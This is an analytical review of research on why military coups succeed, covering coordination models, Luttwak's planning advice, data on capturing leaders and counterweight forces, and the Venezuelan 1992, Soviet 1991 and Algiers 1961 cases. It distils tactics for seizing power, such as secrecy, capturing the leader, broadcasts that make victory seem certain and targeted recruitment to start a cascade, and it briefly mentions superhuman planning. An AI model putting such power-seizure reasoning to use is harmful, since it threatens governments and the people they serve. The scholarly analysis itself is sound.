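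Economists have partly solved this selection problem for other questions about coups. *Political Man on Horseback* (Meyersson 2016) estimates how coups affect economic growth by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, so every country in the comparison was unstable enough to have an attempt. This helps separate a coup's effects from the conditions that caused it, but it cannot show why some attempts succeeded.

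No study appears to have used a rotation schedule, or a similar source of chance variation, to test how a coup leader's position affects success. Singh's regressions are probably the closest substitute, but they include only coups that someone chose to launch. They cannot show how often the same leaders would have succeeded if they could not choose when to act.

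## Models of how officers choose a side

Selection may produce part of the gap between elite and combat officers, but it does not explain why elite officers get so many good chances. Naunihal Singh argues that most commanders are still undecided in the first hours of a coup, and that senior officers do well because they can convince those commanders that everyone else is about to back it.

### Singh's coordination theory

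A battalion commander who learns that soldiers have surrounded the presidential palace wants to avoid a fight inside the army. Both sides in a coup hope to govern the country afterwards, so neither gains much from ruining it in a civil war. Officers also told Singh that they were unwilling to sacrifice their subordinates to a lost cause, according to The Strategy Bridge. The commander also wants to avoid joining the losing side, whose members may face prison or a firing squad.

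Joining whichever side the rest of the army takes serves both aims, so the commander tries to guess what the others will do, knowing that they are doing the same.

Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in a review by the political science site Good Authority). If commanders expect the coup to win, they join it, and it can win because they joined. Singh calls creating the impression that the coup will win "making a fact". An unpopular coup can therefore succeed, and a popular one can fail, depending on what commanders expect.

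Singh models the choice as a standard game called the battle of the sexes. Suppose one officer prefers the coup and another prefers the government, but both would rather be on the same side than fight. Each officer gets 2 if both back the side that officer prefers, 1 if both back the other side, and 0 if they split. An officer who favours the coup but is sure the other will stay loyal does better by staying loyal too, getting 1 instead of 0. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both officers join the coup and one where both stay loyal, and their preferences don't determine which one happens.

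Singh's evidence comes largely from hundreds of hours of interviews, many about seven coup attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. According to Orbach, most of the officers interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They were recalling these decisions years later, and an officer who backed a junta that later fell into disgrace has reason to describe the choice as prudent rather than political. Orbach also worries that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from one country.

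### One officer's choice

Suppose that being on the winning side is worth 1 to an officer, whichever side that is. Backing a failed coup costs 4. Backing a government that falls costs only 2, perhaps because new rulers need experienced officers and can forgive those who did their duty. If p is the chance that the coup succeeds, the two choices are worth

Join: p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

Stay loyal: (1 − p) − 2p = 1 − 3p

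Joining is better when 5p − 4 is greater than 1 − 3p, or when p is above 5/8 (62.5 percent). At even odds the officer stays loyal, because joining is worth −1.5 and loyalty is worth −0.5.

The threshold depends on the punishments. If the penalty were the same for both kinds of defeat, the threshold would be 50 percent. If the plotters were notorious for purges, and the penalty for backing a defeated government were 6, it would drop to about 42 percent. This illustrates why a reputation for savagery can help a side in Capozza's model.

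The calculation leaves out the officer's politics, but adding them may not change the threshold. Suppose the officer detests the president and would gain an extra 3 from the president's fall. The officer gets that 3 if the coup succeeds, whichever side the officer took, so it adds 3p to the expected payoff of both choices and the threshold stays at 62.5 percent. This agrees with what the Ghanaian officers told Singh. But it holds only if one officer's decision cannot change the result. A commander with tanks next to the palace may well decide the outcome, so political beliefs should matter a good deal to that commander's choice.

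Now suppose that someone announces on the radio that the whole army has joined the coup. Before the broadcast, the officer put the chance of success at 40 percent. The words prove little by themselves, since plotters who are losing have every reason to use them too. The officer has to ask how much more likely this speaker would be to make the announcement in a coup that succeeds than in one that fails. For a chief of staff, who can find out what the other commanders intend and might stay off the air if they had refused, say it is three times as likely. For a captain, who knows less and has already risked everything, say it is one and a half times. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds by this ratio:

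Chief of staff: (40 ÷ 60) × 3 = 2, or a 67 percent chance of success

Captain: (40 ÷ 60) × 1.5 = 1, or a 50 percent chance

The officer joins the chief of staff but not the captain, although both made the same announcement. The ratios are invented, but any speaker with a ratio above 2.5 would persuade this officer. Even an officer who recognizes the chief of staff's bluff might join if the other commanders seem likely to believe it.

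Governments can bluff as well. Edmond (2011), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, models a regime that pays for propaganda to make itself look harder to overthrow than it is. During a coup, officers may therefore hear confident announcements from both the plotters and the government, and have to judge which side other officers will believe.

Real commanders can also stay in their barracks and wait. If waiting is worth 0, the officer defends the government only when the coup's chances are below 33 percent, and joins the coup only when they are above 80 percent. The chief of staff's broadcast raised the estimate to 67 percent, so the officer would wait rather than join. But if the plotters already hold the capital, they may only need the other commanders to wait.

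### A cascade of ten commanders

One commander's decision also changes the odds for the next. Suppose there are ten commanders, and each will join once a certain number of others have done so:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

One of an army's ten commanders joins a coup without waiting for anyone. None of the others will join until at least two have, so the coup stalls with a single member. If one of the commanders waiting for two had been willing to follow just one, that commander would have joined, and the rest would have followed one by one until all ten were in. Two armies with almost the same level of discontent can therefore produce a failed coup by a lone commander in one case and a unanimous coup in the other.

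A superior who can bring in any three commanders at the start also completes the cascade. One is enough if it isn't the commander who would have joined anyway, because the recruit and that commander together make two. Bringing in three leaves a margin for error. If the two commanders who were waiting for two others turned out to be waiting for three, one recruit would be too few, but any three would still complete the cascade.

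A captain could start the same cascade by persuading one commander, but would first have to know whom to ask, and could be arrested if the commander refused. A general can give an order instead, and may not have to explain its purpose.

A cascade may not start even when everyone hates the government. *Lesson 8*, a set of course notes on game theory, describes a simplified version of a model by Timur Kuran in which everyone wants the regime to fall but knows that people who joined a small protest would be imprisoned or killed. They may therefore all stay at home and wait for a crowd to form.

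### Common knowledge

The cascade works when commanders can see who has already joined. Often they can't, and then their decisions depend partly on what they think the others know. Suppose the chief of staff telephones ten commanders one by one and tells each that the army will remove the president tonight. All ten now know about the plan, but each might wonder whether the others were told, or whether the others doubt that anyone else was. A commander who would gladly move with nine colleagues might hold back because of these doubts alone.

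If the chief of staff tells all the commanders the plan in the same room, this doubt disappears. Each commander hears the plan, sees the others hear it, and sees them notice that everyone else has heard it too. The plan is then common knowledge, which means everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Singh's theory draws on the work of Michael Chwe, whose book *Rational Ritual* is about how public events create common knowledge.

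Suppose the chief of staff then asks for objections and nobody speaks. The silence shows that nobody was prepared to be the first to resist. It doesn't prove that the commanders support the coup, since some may be afraid to speak, and everyone in the room understands this. Resistance is a coordination problem too, since a commander who defends the president alone will probably lose. After the meeting, each commander has more reason to expect the others to go along with the coup.

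The same publicity makes such a meeting dangerous for the chief of staff. If one respected commander objects, everyone sees it, and others who were unwilling to object alone may speak up. The captain at the supply depot in the hypothetical republic has neither the opportunity nor the danger, because a captain has no authority to call the meeting.

A broadcast can partly substitute for a meeting. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that broadcast media reach a very large number of people quickly and create common knowledge. But listeners cannot see one another, so they learn what the plotters claim without learning how the other commanders reacted. The speaker's standing therefore probably matters more in a broadcast than in a meeting.

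### Private signals and public ones

Commanders often have to choose sides at about the same time, using rumours and incomplete reports. If they all know that the government will fall if half of them join the coup, then everyone joining and everyone staying loyal are both stable outcomes. In a global game, each player instead receives a private signal that differs slightly from the truth. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced these games in 1993 and showed that even a little private uncertainty can leave only one stable outcome.

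The argument starts with a commander whose private report suggests that the government is collapsing by itself. This commander will join the coup regardless of what the others do. Commanders whose reports are slightly less bad for the government expect such people to join, so they join too, and the same reasoning applies to successively milder reports. At the other extreme, a commander who thinks the government cannot fall will stay loyal, which makes loyalty safer for commanders who are a little less sure. If the errors in the private reports are small enough, the two lines of reasoning meet at a single cutoff that separates the commanders who join from those who stay loyal.

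Suppose all the commanders have the same stakes, each will join only if the coup has at least a 62.5 percent chance of success, and their reports contain only tiny errors. A commander whose report is exactly at the cutoff for joining can't tell whether most colleagues have better or worse news, and should think that any share of them, from none to all, is equally likely to join. If the coup needs 37.5 percent of the commanders, the chance of getting at least that many is 62.5 percent, which is just enough. A coup that needs fewer commanders succeeds, while one that needs more fails, even if it would have succeeded had everyone joined. Baker and colleagues derive the same result for the version of their model in which the errors shrink towards zero.

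People may not reason the way global games assume. Baker and colleagues cite one set of laboratory experiments that gave only limited support to the model's predictions, and another in which a simpler theory often did better. The simpler theory assumes that people think only a few steps ahead about what others will do. Officers who reason like that during a coup might rely even more on an obvious cue, such as the rank of the person in charge, but the experiments did not test this.

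There can again be more than one stable outcome if everyone has the same precise information about the government's strength, as Malis and Smith (2022) note in a study of foreign leaders who give an embattled government diplomatic support. Noisy private signals can have the same effect. Baker and colleagues calculate that their model has a single stable outcome only if the noise stays below about 2.5 times the usual variation in governments' strength. They typically estimate it at about 1.75 times, which leaves some margin, but the estimate relies on their rough classification of attempts as large or small.

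They also simulated what would have happened if potential participants had had more reliable information. The number of successful coups hardly changed from the observed 173, while the number of large attempts that failed fell from three to about one. Better information mostly kept people from joining coups that would have failed. The small effect isn't strong evidence against Singh's account, because the simulation makes each person's private estimate more accurate, whereas the plotters Singh describes change everyone's expectations at the same time.

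Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, show how a public signal can come from outside the army. In their model, citizens deciding whether to protest and elites deciding whether to attempt a coup both have to coordinate against the same leader. A large protest reveals what many citizens know about the leader's weakness. An officer who sees it also knows that other officers have seen it, so the elites "overreact" to the protest, responding more than they would to a secret report with the same information. If the model is right, protests should help plotters more where the media are free, and Casper and Tyson find that protests have a stronger effect on coups in such countries.

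An earlier coup can also be a public signal. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) models an army in which each officer wants to rebel only if others do. When a government survives an attempt, all the officers learn that it is relatively strong, and each knows that the others have learned this too. They may then stay loyal however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the rest to do the same. The model also allows other outcomes, including later coups. It helps explain why new regimes are prone to coups and why a grievance such as low pay may have no clear effect on coups in older ones.

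Little's model fits Singh's finding that successful coups tend to follow successful ones. According to The Strategy Bridge, past failures may not always discourage officers, who can blame them on incompetent plotters if a respected new leader comes forward. A respected leader could therefore be especially valuable in a country where recent coups have failed.

### What seniority may supply

In these models, one way a senior officer can help a coup is by ordering in units whose commanders never make a choice of their own. Their obedience lets the officer add the first members of a cascade without persuading them. How far this works depends on whose orders the soldiers regard as final. In the Japanese revolt of February 1936, according to Orbach, some undecided officers considered joining the rebels until the emperor, whose authority even the rebels regarded as divine, intervened.

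A senior officer's claims about what others will do may also be more credible. The chief of staff in the example changed the officer's estimate even though he commanded no soldiers. But a claim has to fit what listeners already believe about the rest of the army. In July 1944, German conspirators assured other officers that the whole army had joined them against Hitler, and for a few hours this influenced many of them. After the radio announced that Hitler was alive, these assurances stopped sounding believable, because both sides assumed that ordinary soldiers would not turn against him. Orbach presents the case as evidence that ideology matters in coups. It can also matter in Singh's theory, if officers consider the ideology of the soldiers around them.

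Finally, seniority may give a coup leader direct control of units that will fight for the leader whatever the rest of the army does. In the global game, such units reduce the number of other commanders a coup needs. Suppose the government will fall if half the commanders join. That is above the 37.5 percent limit, so the coup would fail. If the leader already controls a fifth of the commanders, the coup needs only another 30 percent of the total. That is 37.5 percent of those still free to choose, so the coup just succeeds. A fairly small force can therefore have a large effect, partly because the uncommitted commanders know about it.

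### The hard-power objection

Higher rank usually brings obedience, credibility and force together, so Singh's statistics don't rule out Sutton's suggestion that senior officers succeed more often simply because they have more firepower. Sutton finds the case studies convincing but points out that the quantitative argument relies on only two predictors, rank and the outcome of past coups.

Singh bases this answer partly on interviews, which suggest that most coups are bloodless because officers give up when they expect to lose. Singh also used statistical data to test the view that coups are battles and, according to Orbach, found it inadequate. Singh's evidence includes the Soviet plotters of 1991, who lost despite having much more force than their opponents.

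The lack of bloodshed is the weakest of these points, since it can also fit the view of coups as battles. The Soviet case is better evidence that force on paper isn't enough. But the plotters there doubted that their own troops would obey them, so the case may be as much about obedience as about credibility. The effect of past coups is harder to explain by force, since a successful coup five years ago doesn't give today's plotters more soldiers. But some lasting weakness in the government could have made both coups easier.

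One of Singh's own cases is also a problem for the theory. In 1967, plotters in Ghana gained control of the messages reaching the army and discouraged senior officers from opposing them. Singh sees this as a coup that nearly succeeded through coordination. But loyal middle-ranking officers then confronted and arrested the plotters, and The Strategy Bridge concludes that loyalty was stronger than messaging. A defender of Singh could reply that the arrests show only that the plotters had not convinced everyone, but if every failure is explained that way, no coup could refute the theory.

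To test this, researchers would need cases in which someone has some of the advantages of seniority but not others. A respected retired general, for example, may know every commander in the army but has no troops and no legal power to give orders.

| Situation | If obedience matters most | If credibility matters most | If direct force matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retired general without troops leads the coup | Little advantage | Clear advantage | No advantage |
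| A technical fault stops a division commander's broadcast | The division still moves | Much of the advantage disappears | Most of the advantage remains |
| Distant units are out of reach of the plotters' troops | They follow if the leader is in their chain of command | They follow once they believe others have | They have little reason to follow early |

It would also help to know when commanders decided. Credibility is the more likely cause if they declare their support soon after an announcement, before the plotters' troops could threaten them, but Sutton's objection looks stronger if they hold out until they face a superior force. Diaries, radio logs and court-martial records might show this timing for some coups.

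A broader study could record how many soldiers the plotters controlled at the start and check whether leaders in higher positions still did better when they had the same number of soldiers. Albrecht and colleagues have already recorded whether the leaders belonged to the political elite. Counting the soldiers would be harder because cross-national datasets rarely record how many people took part, as Baker and colleagues found. The comparison would also have to account for selection.

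## Studies of planning and execution

Senior officers often command more force than their juniors, but plotters also have to use their force well. The best-known argument that skill decides coups is *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968), by the strategist Edward Luttwak. Plotters start as a small minority of the armed forces, and the rest could crush them if they had time to organize. Luttwak therefore stresses secrecy, which keeps the government from striking first, and speed, which lets the plotters finish before other units react. Plotters also have to neutralize anyone who could lead a resistance, above all the head of government. Luttwak warns that a single loyal formation could defeat a coup, so one oversight could ruin a promising attempt.

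Orbach associates Luttwak's handbook with the view that coups are battles. This is only partly right, because Luttwak also expected loyalists to give up once they believed that nobody could stop the coup. He thought this belief came mostly from what the plotters do in the first hours, which a clever captain could plan as well as a general. Singh would agree that the belief makes loyalists give up, but thinks it comes from what other commanders hear and who says it.

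### Capturing the leader

For decades, nobody tested Luttwak's advice about the head of government with data from many countries, until Matthews (2025) did so in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*. The paper covers 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 193 succeeded. Matthews used news reports, biographies and histories to find out whether the plotters detained the leader at any point. Leaders who later escaped or whom the plotters killed in detention count as captured, but leaders whom rebels surrounded and never seized do not. Success still means holding power for seven days, so a coup can fail after capturing the leader or succeed without doing so.

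Capture strongly predicts success. With other factors held at their median values, Matthews's model gives plotters an 84 percent chance of winning if they capture the leader and a 25 percent chance if they don't. As an odds ratio, this is

(84 ÷ 16) ÷ (25.2 ÷ 74.8) ≈ 16

The ratio for elite officers against combat officers was 7.9. That figure came from raw success rates, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but capture seems to predict success at least as well as the leaders' political standing does.

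Matthews controlled for rank, using De Bruin's data on whether a general led each coup, as well as for democracy, the size and funding of the army, economic conditions, recent revolutions, the time since the last coup and the Cold War. Leadership by a general and capture each still predicted success after the model accounted for the other. Nearly all of Matthews's alternative tests, which include a different list of coups and comparisons within countries, gave similar results.

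This is probably the best cross-national evidence that execution matters, but plotters can also capture the leader because they are already winning. In 2020, after the period Matthews studied, soldiers in Mali arrested President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta and made him resign, and the National Guard did nothing to stop them. The arrest may have persuaded the guardsmen to stand aside, or they may have stood aside earlier and made him easy to arrest. A dataset that records only whether the plotters ever held the leader cannot distinguish these explanations.

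The control for rank is also crude, since it only separates generals from everyone else and ignores access. In the hypothetical republic, the major who commands the palace guard could arrest the president more easily than anyone else, but would count the same as any other officer below the rank of general. Matthews excluded coups involving presidential guards when studying how well guards protect leaders, but included them when estimating how capture affects success. Some of the apparent benefit of capture could therefore come from the plotters' position.

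Position can also make good execution possible. Suppose a general has a 70 percent chance of capturing the leader, a captain has a 40 percent chance, and they differ in no other way that matters. With Matthews's success rates of 84 percent when the leader is captured and 25 percent otherwise, the general would succeed about 66 percent of the time and the captain about 49 percent. A regression that controlled for capture would find that rank had no effect, even though position caused the whole difference. Generals capture leaders more often in Matthews's results, so the advantage of rank that remains after the model controls for capture understates its full effect.

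Matthews uses leadership by a general as a partial measure of how good the plan was, reasoning that generals have better resources and know the government's weaknesses. Singh uses rank as a sign of the ability to shape expectations. Both interpretations are reasonable, and a regression with a single variable for rank cannot distinguish between them.

The strongest defence against capture in these data is a presidential guard, a small elite unit that protects the leader. Plotters captured the leader in an estimated 56 percent of attempts where there was no such guard and 28 percent where there was one. For coups led by generals, the estimates are 69 and 39 percent. If capture really causes the difference in success, and a guard helps only by preventing capture, these figures imply the following chances for the plotters:

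No guard: 0.556 × 84 + 0.444 × 25.2 ≈ 58 percent

Guard: 0.281 × 84 + 0.719 × 25.2 ≈ 42 percent

Matthews illustrates this with two coups by officers below the rank of general. In November 1960, colonels in South Vietnam carried out most of their plan in Saigon, but the presidential guard kept them out of Ngo Dinh Diem's palace. While the guard held out, Diem's aides called in two divisions from outside the city, and the coup collapsed. In August 1975, junior officers in Bangladesh with two battalions killed President Sheikh Mujibur Rahman at home in the early morning and took power. He had a militia of 30,000 but no presidential guard. The Bangladesh coup fits Luttwak's view especially well, since a fast and secret attack succeeded before a much larger force could act.

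### Counterweight forces

Rulers use presidential guards, militias, secret police and other armed bodies outside the generals' control as counterweights to the army. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who have such forces. Their commanders rarely meet army officers, so plotters may have trouble recruiting them or predicting what they will do. The forces may also fight a coup because they expect a new regime to disband them. De Bruin examined sixteen coup attempts in detail, twelve of which failed. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of the book that grew out of the article, the threat of resistance mattered much more than plotters' coordination problems.

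This result gives the battle view some support. A commander who would lose everything if the coup succeeded has little reason to join it just because it is winning. But resistance also affects expectations, because gunfire at the palace shows every other commander in the capital that the outcome is still open.

Counterweight forces also reduce the advantage of a high position. A chief of staff can order army units into the capital but has no authority over a militia that answers directly to the president. A captain, who could not give such orders anyway, loses less. If obedience from subordinates explains much of senior officers' success, counterweights should narrow the gap in success rates between elite and combat officers. Researchers could test this by combining De Bruin's data on security forces with Albrecht and colleagues' list of coups.

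De Bruin did not find that counterweights reduce the number of coup attempts, although Powell's earlier results suggested that they do. In De Bruin's data, attempts were actually more likely in the year after a ruler created a new counterweight. The Strategy Bridge notes that De Bruin could not rule out the alternative explanation that rulers create counterweights when they already fear a coup.

These findings seem to conflict with Capozza's model, which implies that stronger governments face fewer attempts but the same success rate. De Bruin found a lower success rate and no drop in attempts. Both could be right if a new force threatens the army's money and status. Soldiers then have more to lose by waiting and may accept worse odds, as the army chief who feared a purge did in the earlier example. In that case, counterweights would lower the success rate partly by making plotters desperate.

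Matthews found no significant link between the number of counterweight forces and coup success, but this doesn't contradict De Bruin. Matthews's model controls for whether the plotters captured the leader, so if counterweights work partly by preventing capture, the model's estimate of their effect leaves that part out. The model also covers fewer coups than the models without data on counterweights.

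### What plotters broadcast

Plotters also have to plan what they tell the rest of the army. Writers on coups have long emphasized control of radio and television stations. According to Orbach, Singh adds that the content of the broadcast is just as important, and that plotters should use it to persuade other commanders that the coup has already won, not to argue that their cause is just.

Singh applied this to Venezuela after the opposition leader Juan Guaidó called on soldiers to rise against President Nicolás Maduro in 2019 and few did. In the interview *Why Juan Guaidó's "Coup" Failed*, Singh told GZERO Media that announcing the uprising on Twitter was a mistake, because officers would not all see the message at once and would not want state intelligence to know they followed Guaidó's account. Guaidó also appeared with a few low-ranking soldiers behind him, which left viewers unsure who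 supported him. Singh thought standing beside generals would have had a very different effect. With better planning, Guaidó could have avoided relying on Twitter, but he could not have appeared with generals unless some were willing.

### Venezuela in February 1992

On 4 February 1992, Lieutenant Colonel Hugo Chávez and other middle-ranking officers tried to overthrow Venezuela's president, Carlos Andrés Pérez. They had been organizing inside the army since the early 1980s. According to *The Crisis in Venezuelan Civil-Military Relations* (Trinkunas, 2002), their movement reportedly included a tenth of all army officers, and its leaders had obtained command of troops in five major cities. Only about 12 percent of Venezuelans approved of Pérez. Trinkunas writes that most standard theories would have predicted that the coup would succeed.

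The director of the military academy discovered the plot on 3 February and warned the high command. The plotters meant to seize Pérez at an air base when he returned from Switzerland, but his plane left New York late and landed at the civilian airport. His escort then fought off an attack at his residence. Pérez fled to the presidential palace. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Loyal Troops Seize Venezuela Coup Leaders*, rebels there reportedly came within several rooms of him before loyal troops got him out. The plotters failed to improvise, and loyal forces surrounded those in the capital and forced them to surrender.

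Luttwak's framework explains this failure easily. The plotters lost secrecy and then lost the president, which gave loyal commanders time to organize.

The coup attempt also fits Singh's emphasis on broadcasts. Pérez addressed the country several times that day, while the rebels failed to air a message that Chávez had recorded in advance. One rebel leader spoke on the air from Maracay, but the Los Angeles Times quotes him as blaming "social unrest" and "military discontent". Singh considers this kind of justification useless, although the newspaper may have left out other parts of the speech. Chávez appeared on television only after his arrest, to say that the plotters had called off the coup. That speech made him famous, and Venezuelans elected him president in 1998.

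A better speech might not have saved the coup, because the high command had opposed it from the start. The defence minister could tell reporters that almost all bases were loyal, and officers had good reason to believe the minister over a lieutenant colonel.

Trinkunas attributes the failure of Chávez's coup largely to divisions that civilian governments had built into the armed forces after 1958. The army, navy, air force and national guard trained and served apart, so junior officers made few friends in the other services. In ten years of preparation, Chávez's group found almost no partners there. Generals and admirals, however, held positions that let them work together with the government and send units from several services against the rebels.

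A second coup attempt followed on 27 November. Its leaders, Admiral Hernán Grüber Odreman and General Francisco Visconti, outranked Chávez and tried to correct the mistakes of February. They contacted civilian politicians, other senior officers and all four services. Rebels also took over the state television station. *VTV's Darkest Day* (Caracas Chronicles, 2017) recounts a childhood memory of them repeatedly playing a taped message from the imprisoned Chávez. The attempt failed anyway. Senior commanders learned of it before it began, and army officers who had promised ground troops stayed out.

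This second failure suggests that neither high rank nor planning is enough for a coup to succeed. The leaders had high rank, but they came from the navy and air force and could not order the army to move. The broadcast fit poorly with Singh's advice, because a prisoner calling for an uprising was unlikely to convince people that it had already won. Widening the conspiracy was supposed to fix February's narrow support, but it also created more opportunities for betrayal. The two attempts are hard to compare directly because the government had learned from February too. It had raised officers' pay by 30 percent, moved commanders around more often and put colonels and generals in charge of units that majors and lieutenant colonels used to lead.

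### Judging a plan after it fails

Chávez's plan now has a poor reputation. Caracas Chronicles' *To recall is to live* (2013), an opinion piece, says the coup failed because he did not cover every exit from the palace, even though he had prepared for more than ten years and had perhaps twenty times as many men as the defenders. Trinkunas gives more weight to chance, including the delayed flight, and to the divided officer corps. People might now cite the same plan as an example of patience and daring if someone had stopped the president's car.

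Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was once it is known. It could easily produce false evidence that planning matters. Suppose that planning makes no difference, and that 100 of 200 coups succeed. Historians who know the results describe 70 of the winners as well planned, and 30 of the losers. Anyone who relied on their descriptions would find that well-planned coups succeed 70 percent of the time and badly planned ones 30 percent. That gap is almost as large as the real one between elite and combat officers.

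Studies of failed coups have a related problem. Kebschull's 1994 article *Operation ‘just missed’* draws lessons from failed attempts, which scholars had mostly neglected. Researchers can learn from these cases what went wrong, but not how often successful plotters made the same mistakes. For example, if leaks preceded 60 percent of failures and 55 percent of successes, someone who studied only the failures would think leaks were a major cause, even though they were almost as common in successes.

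Scoring each plan without knowing how the coup ended would address this problem, but no dataset appears to do so. The Cline Center records who started each coup, how it ended and what happened to the leader, but one can infer little from this about how well the plotters prepared. Matthews's measure of capture comes closer to measuring preparation, but it describes an event during the coup itself.

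Researchers could collect plans from trial records and memoirs, remove the names, ranks and results, and ask experienced officers to rate them. This would be difficult because trials leave detailed records of failed plots, while winners tend to write their own accounts and have reason to exaggerate their skill. The raters might also recognize famous cases. Including thwarted conspiracies would enlarge the sample, as long as the raters saw only what the plotters had decided before the authorities intervened.

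### Restriction of range

Even a fair score for planning might explain little about which coups succeed, because plotters may not differ much in how well they plan. Officers in the same army attend the same academies and learn similar methods, and the police probably stop many of the worst plots before they become attempts. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Even a factor with a strong effect can't explain much of the variation in results if it barely varies in the data. Positions vary much more than planning, from a captain at a supply depot to a chief of staff.

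Suppose that position and planning add up to a score that determines a coup's prospects, that one unit of either is worth the same, and that the two are unrelated. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread around their average, is 2 for position and 0.5 for planning. Each factor's contribution to the variation is the square of its standard deviation:

Position: 2² = 4

Planning: 0.5² = 0.25

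Position's share: 4 ÷ (4 + 0.25) ≈ 94 percent

Position would account for 94 percent of the explained variation and planning for only 6 percent, even though one unit of either helps equally. Planning four units above average would help as much as a position two standard deviations above average. If planning varied as widely as position, each would account for half of the explained variation.

The standard deviations here are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows why historical coups provide little evidence about extraordinary planners. Four units is eight standard deviations in planning. If planning ability is normally distributed, the best-planned of 500 coups would be only about three standard deviations above average, or 1.5 units. Such a record would contain no direct evidence of what a planner at four units could do, which matters for any argument about superhuman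 planning.

The extra gain from planning might level off well before four units, because a plan can't do better than complete surprise, and after that the uncommitted commanders still have to decide whom to believe. But an exceptional planner might be able to predict which commanders would follow one another and recruit only those needed to start a cascade, as in the example with ten commanders. That would make up for some of the authority a captain lacks.

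Measurement error makes the effect of planning even harder to estimate. If half the variation in a planning score were random error, the estimated benefit of each additional point would fall by about half. Hindsight bias raises the estimate, because raters who know the outcome give winners higher scores. It is hard to know which error is larger without scores made before the outcome.

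## Case histories in which rank and outcome part ways

Elite officers fail in about one coup attempt in four. Those failures, and the victories of junior plotters, help separate the effects of advantages that usually occur together, such as high office, a famous name and many tanks. Because these cases were picked for being unusual, they can help explain why coups succeed or fail but can't show how often they do.

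### The Soviet Union, August 1991

On 19 August 1991 an eight-man committee declared a state of emergency in the Soviet Union and claimed to be governing it. Its members held nearly every post useful for a coup. Dmitri Yazov was the defence minister, and Vladimir Kryuchkov ran the KGB, the security service. Boris Pugo controlled the police as interior minister, and President Mikhail Gorbachev had appointed him only the previous December, according to Russian Life (2016). Gennady Yanayev, the vice president, was the figurehead. The plotters detained Gorbachev in Crimea because he was about to sign a treaty that Yazov thought would break up the union.

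At first the army obeyed Yazov. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), a study from the Institute for National Strategic Studies in Washington, finds no evidence that any general refused when Yazov called the high command together and explained their missions. A tank division and a motorized infantry division sent tanks into Moscow. At midday on 20 August, senior army, police and KGB officers met to plan an attack on the White House, the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin, the Russian republic's president, was leading the resistance. Nobody at the meeting objected. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops, later testified that he had thought the plan dubious but "kept my opinion to myself".

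The silence in that room was weak evidence of support. Grachev and the head of the air force, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, were also negotiating with Yeltsin's side and promised to defy an order to attack. The commander in Leningrad had announced the emergency on radio and television, but by the early hours of 21 August he was neutral. Brian Martin, who studies nonviolent resistance, writes that many officers wanted to see who would win before they backed anyone, and that one general disappeared from public view. When a defence minister presents a plan to a room full of generals, each may accept it only because the others seem to.

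Yeltsin had hardly any troops, so he had to change what the soldiers expected of one another. On the first day he climbed onto a tank outside the White House and called on Russians to defy the coup. An eyewitness writing in The Independent thought his words hardly mattered compared with the picture, which showed the plotters' main opponent standing on one of their own tanks while the crew did nothing. According to The Moscow Times' *Moscow in 1991, Grozny in 1995*, the tanks had no ammunition, so the crew could not have done much, but most people who saw the picture didn't know that. Yeltsin's men also persuaded a major to move six unarmed tanks close to the building. These tanks could not have stopped an attack, but they made it look as if the army had split.

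Yeltsin also gave officers a lawful reason to disobey. He had won a popular election in June, and the Centre for European Reform notes that during the coup he claimed authority over the Soviet security forces on Russian territory. An officer who ignored Yazov could therefore say he was obeying Yeltsin.

The plotters controlled television and closed most newspapers, but they still depended on the staff of the outlets that kept running. Soviet television showed Yanayev's hands shaking at a press conference. At the same event, a journalist from *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, mentioned Yeltsin's condemnation of the coup and his call for a general strike in a question. Printers at *Izvestia*, another newspaper, refused to print the paper without Yeltsin's declaration.

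On the night of 20 August, after hearing how large the crowds around the White House were, Yazov ordered the troops to halt. The next morning he told Kryuchkov that he was "withdrawing from these games". Accounts differ on what changed his mind. Orbach, following Singh, credits misinformation from Yeltsin's side, which portrayed the plotters as decrepit old men whose soldiers were abandoning them, until the plotters no longer trusted their own troops. According to *The Russian Military's Role in Politics*, only a few troops changed sides, and Yazov stopped because attacking with the crowds there would cause major bloodshed and perhaps a civil war. The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* describes commanders who refused to use force, partly because the plotters would not put their orders in writing. That reluctance was itself a bad sign, because plotters who expect to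 win have less reason to fear a written record.

These explanations are compatible, since Yazov could have feared both a massacre and a mutiny. Private promises to disobey are hard to count as defections if the order never comes. The officers' politics don't explain the result well. Viktor Baranets, then a defence ministry spokesman, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *The Soviet August Coup still resonates 20 years later* that the army hated Yeltsin and held back only because it feared civil war. If he is right, the officers cared more about not fighting one another than about who won, which is close to Singh's theory.

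Bad planning is a rival explanation for the coup's failure. The Spectator's *The botched coup that presaged the end of the Soviet Union*, a review of a book by the historian Robert Service, calls the coup "ill-prepared", and Grachev first met with the KGB to plan it only two weeks beforehand. The plotters captured the head of state, which is usually associated with success, but left Yeltsin free. A better plan would have included his arrest, but the plotters still would not have known whether their soldiers would fire on a crowd. Commanders who were willing to send troops into Moscow balked at firing on a crowd.

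### Algiers, April 1961

The four generals who seized Algiers on the night of 21 April 1961 had high rank but no posts. Maurice Challe and Raoul Salan had each commanded the French forces in Algeria. Edmond Jouhaud had been chief of staff of the air force, and André Zeller of the army. All four had since left active service. They wanted to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent.

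A parachute regiment of the Foreign Legion seized the main buildings in Algiers for the generals within hours and captured the commander-in-chief. Some other regiments joined. But the generals no longer had the legal authority to give orders, so every commander elsewhere in Algeria had to decide whether to follow them, and many delayed.

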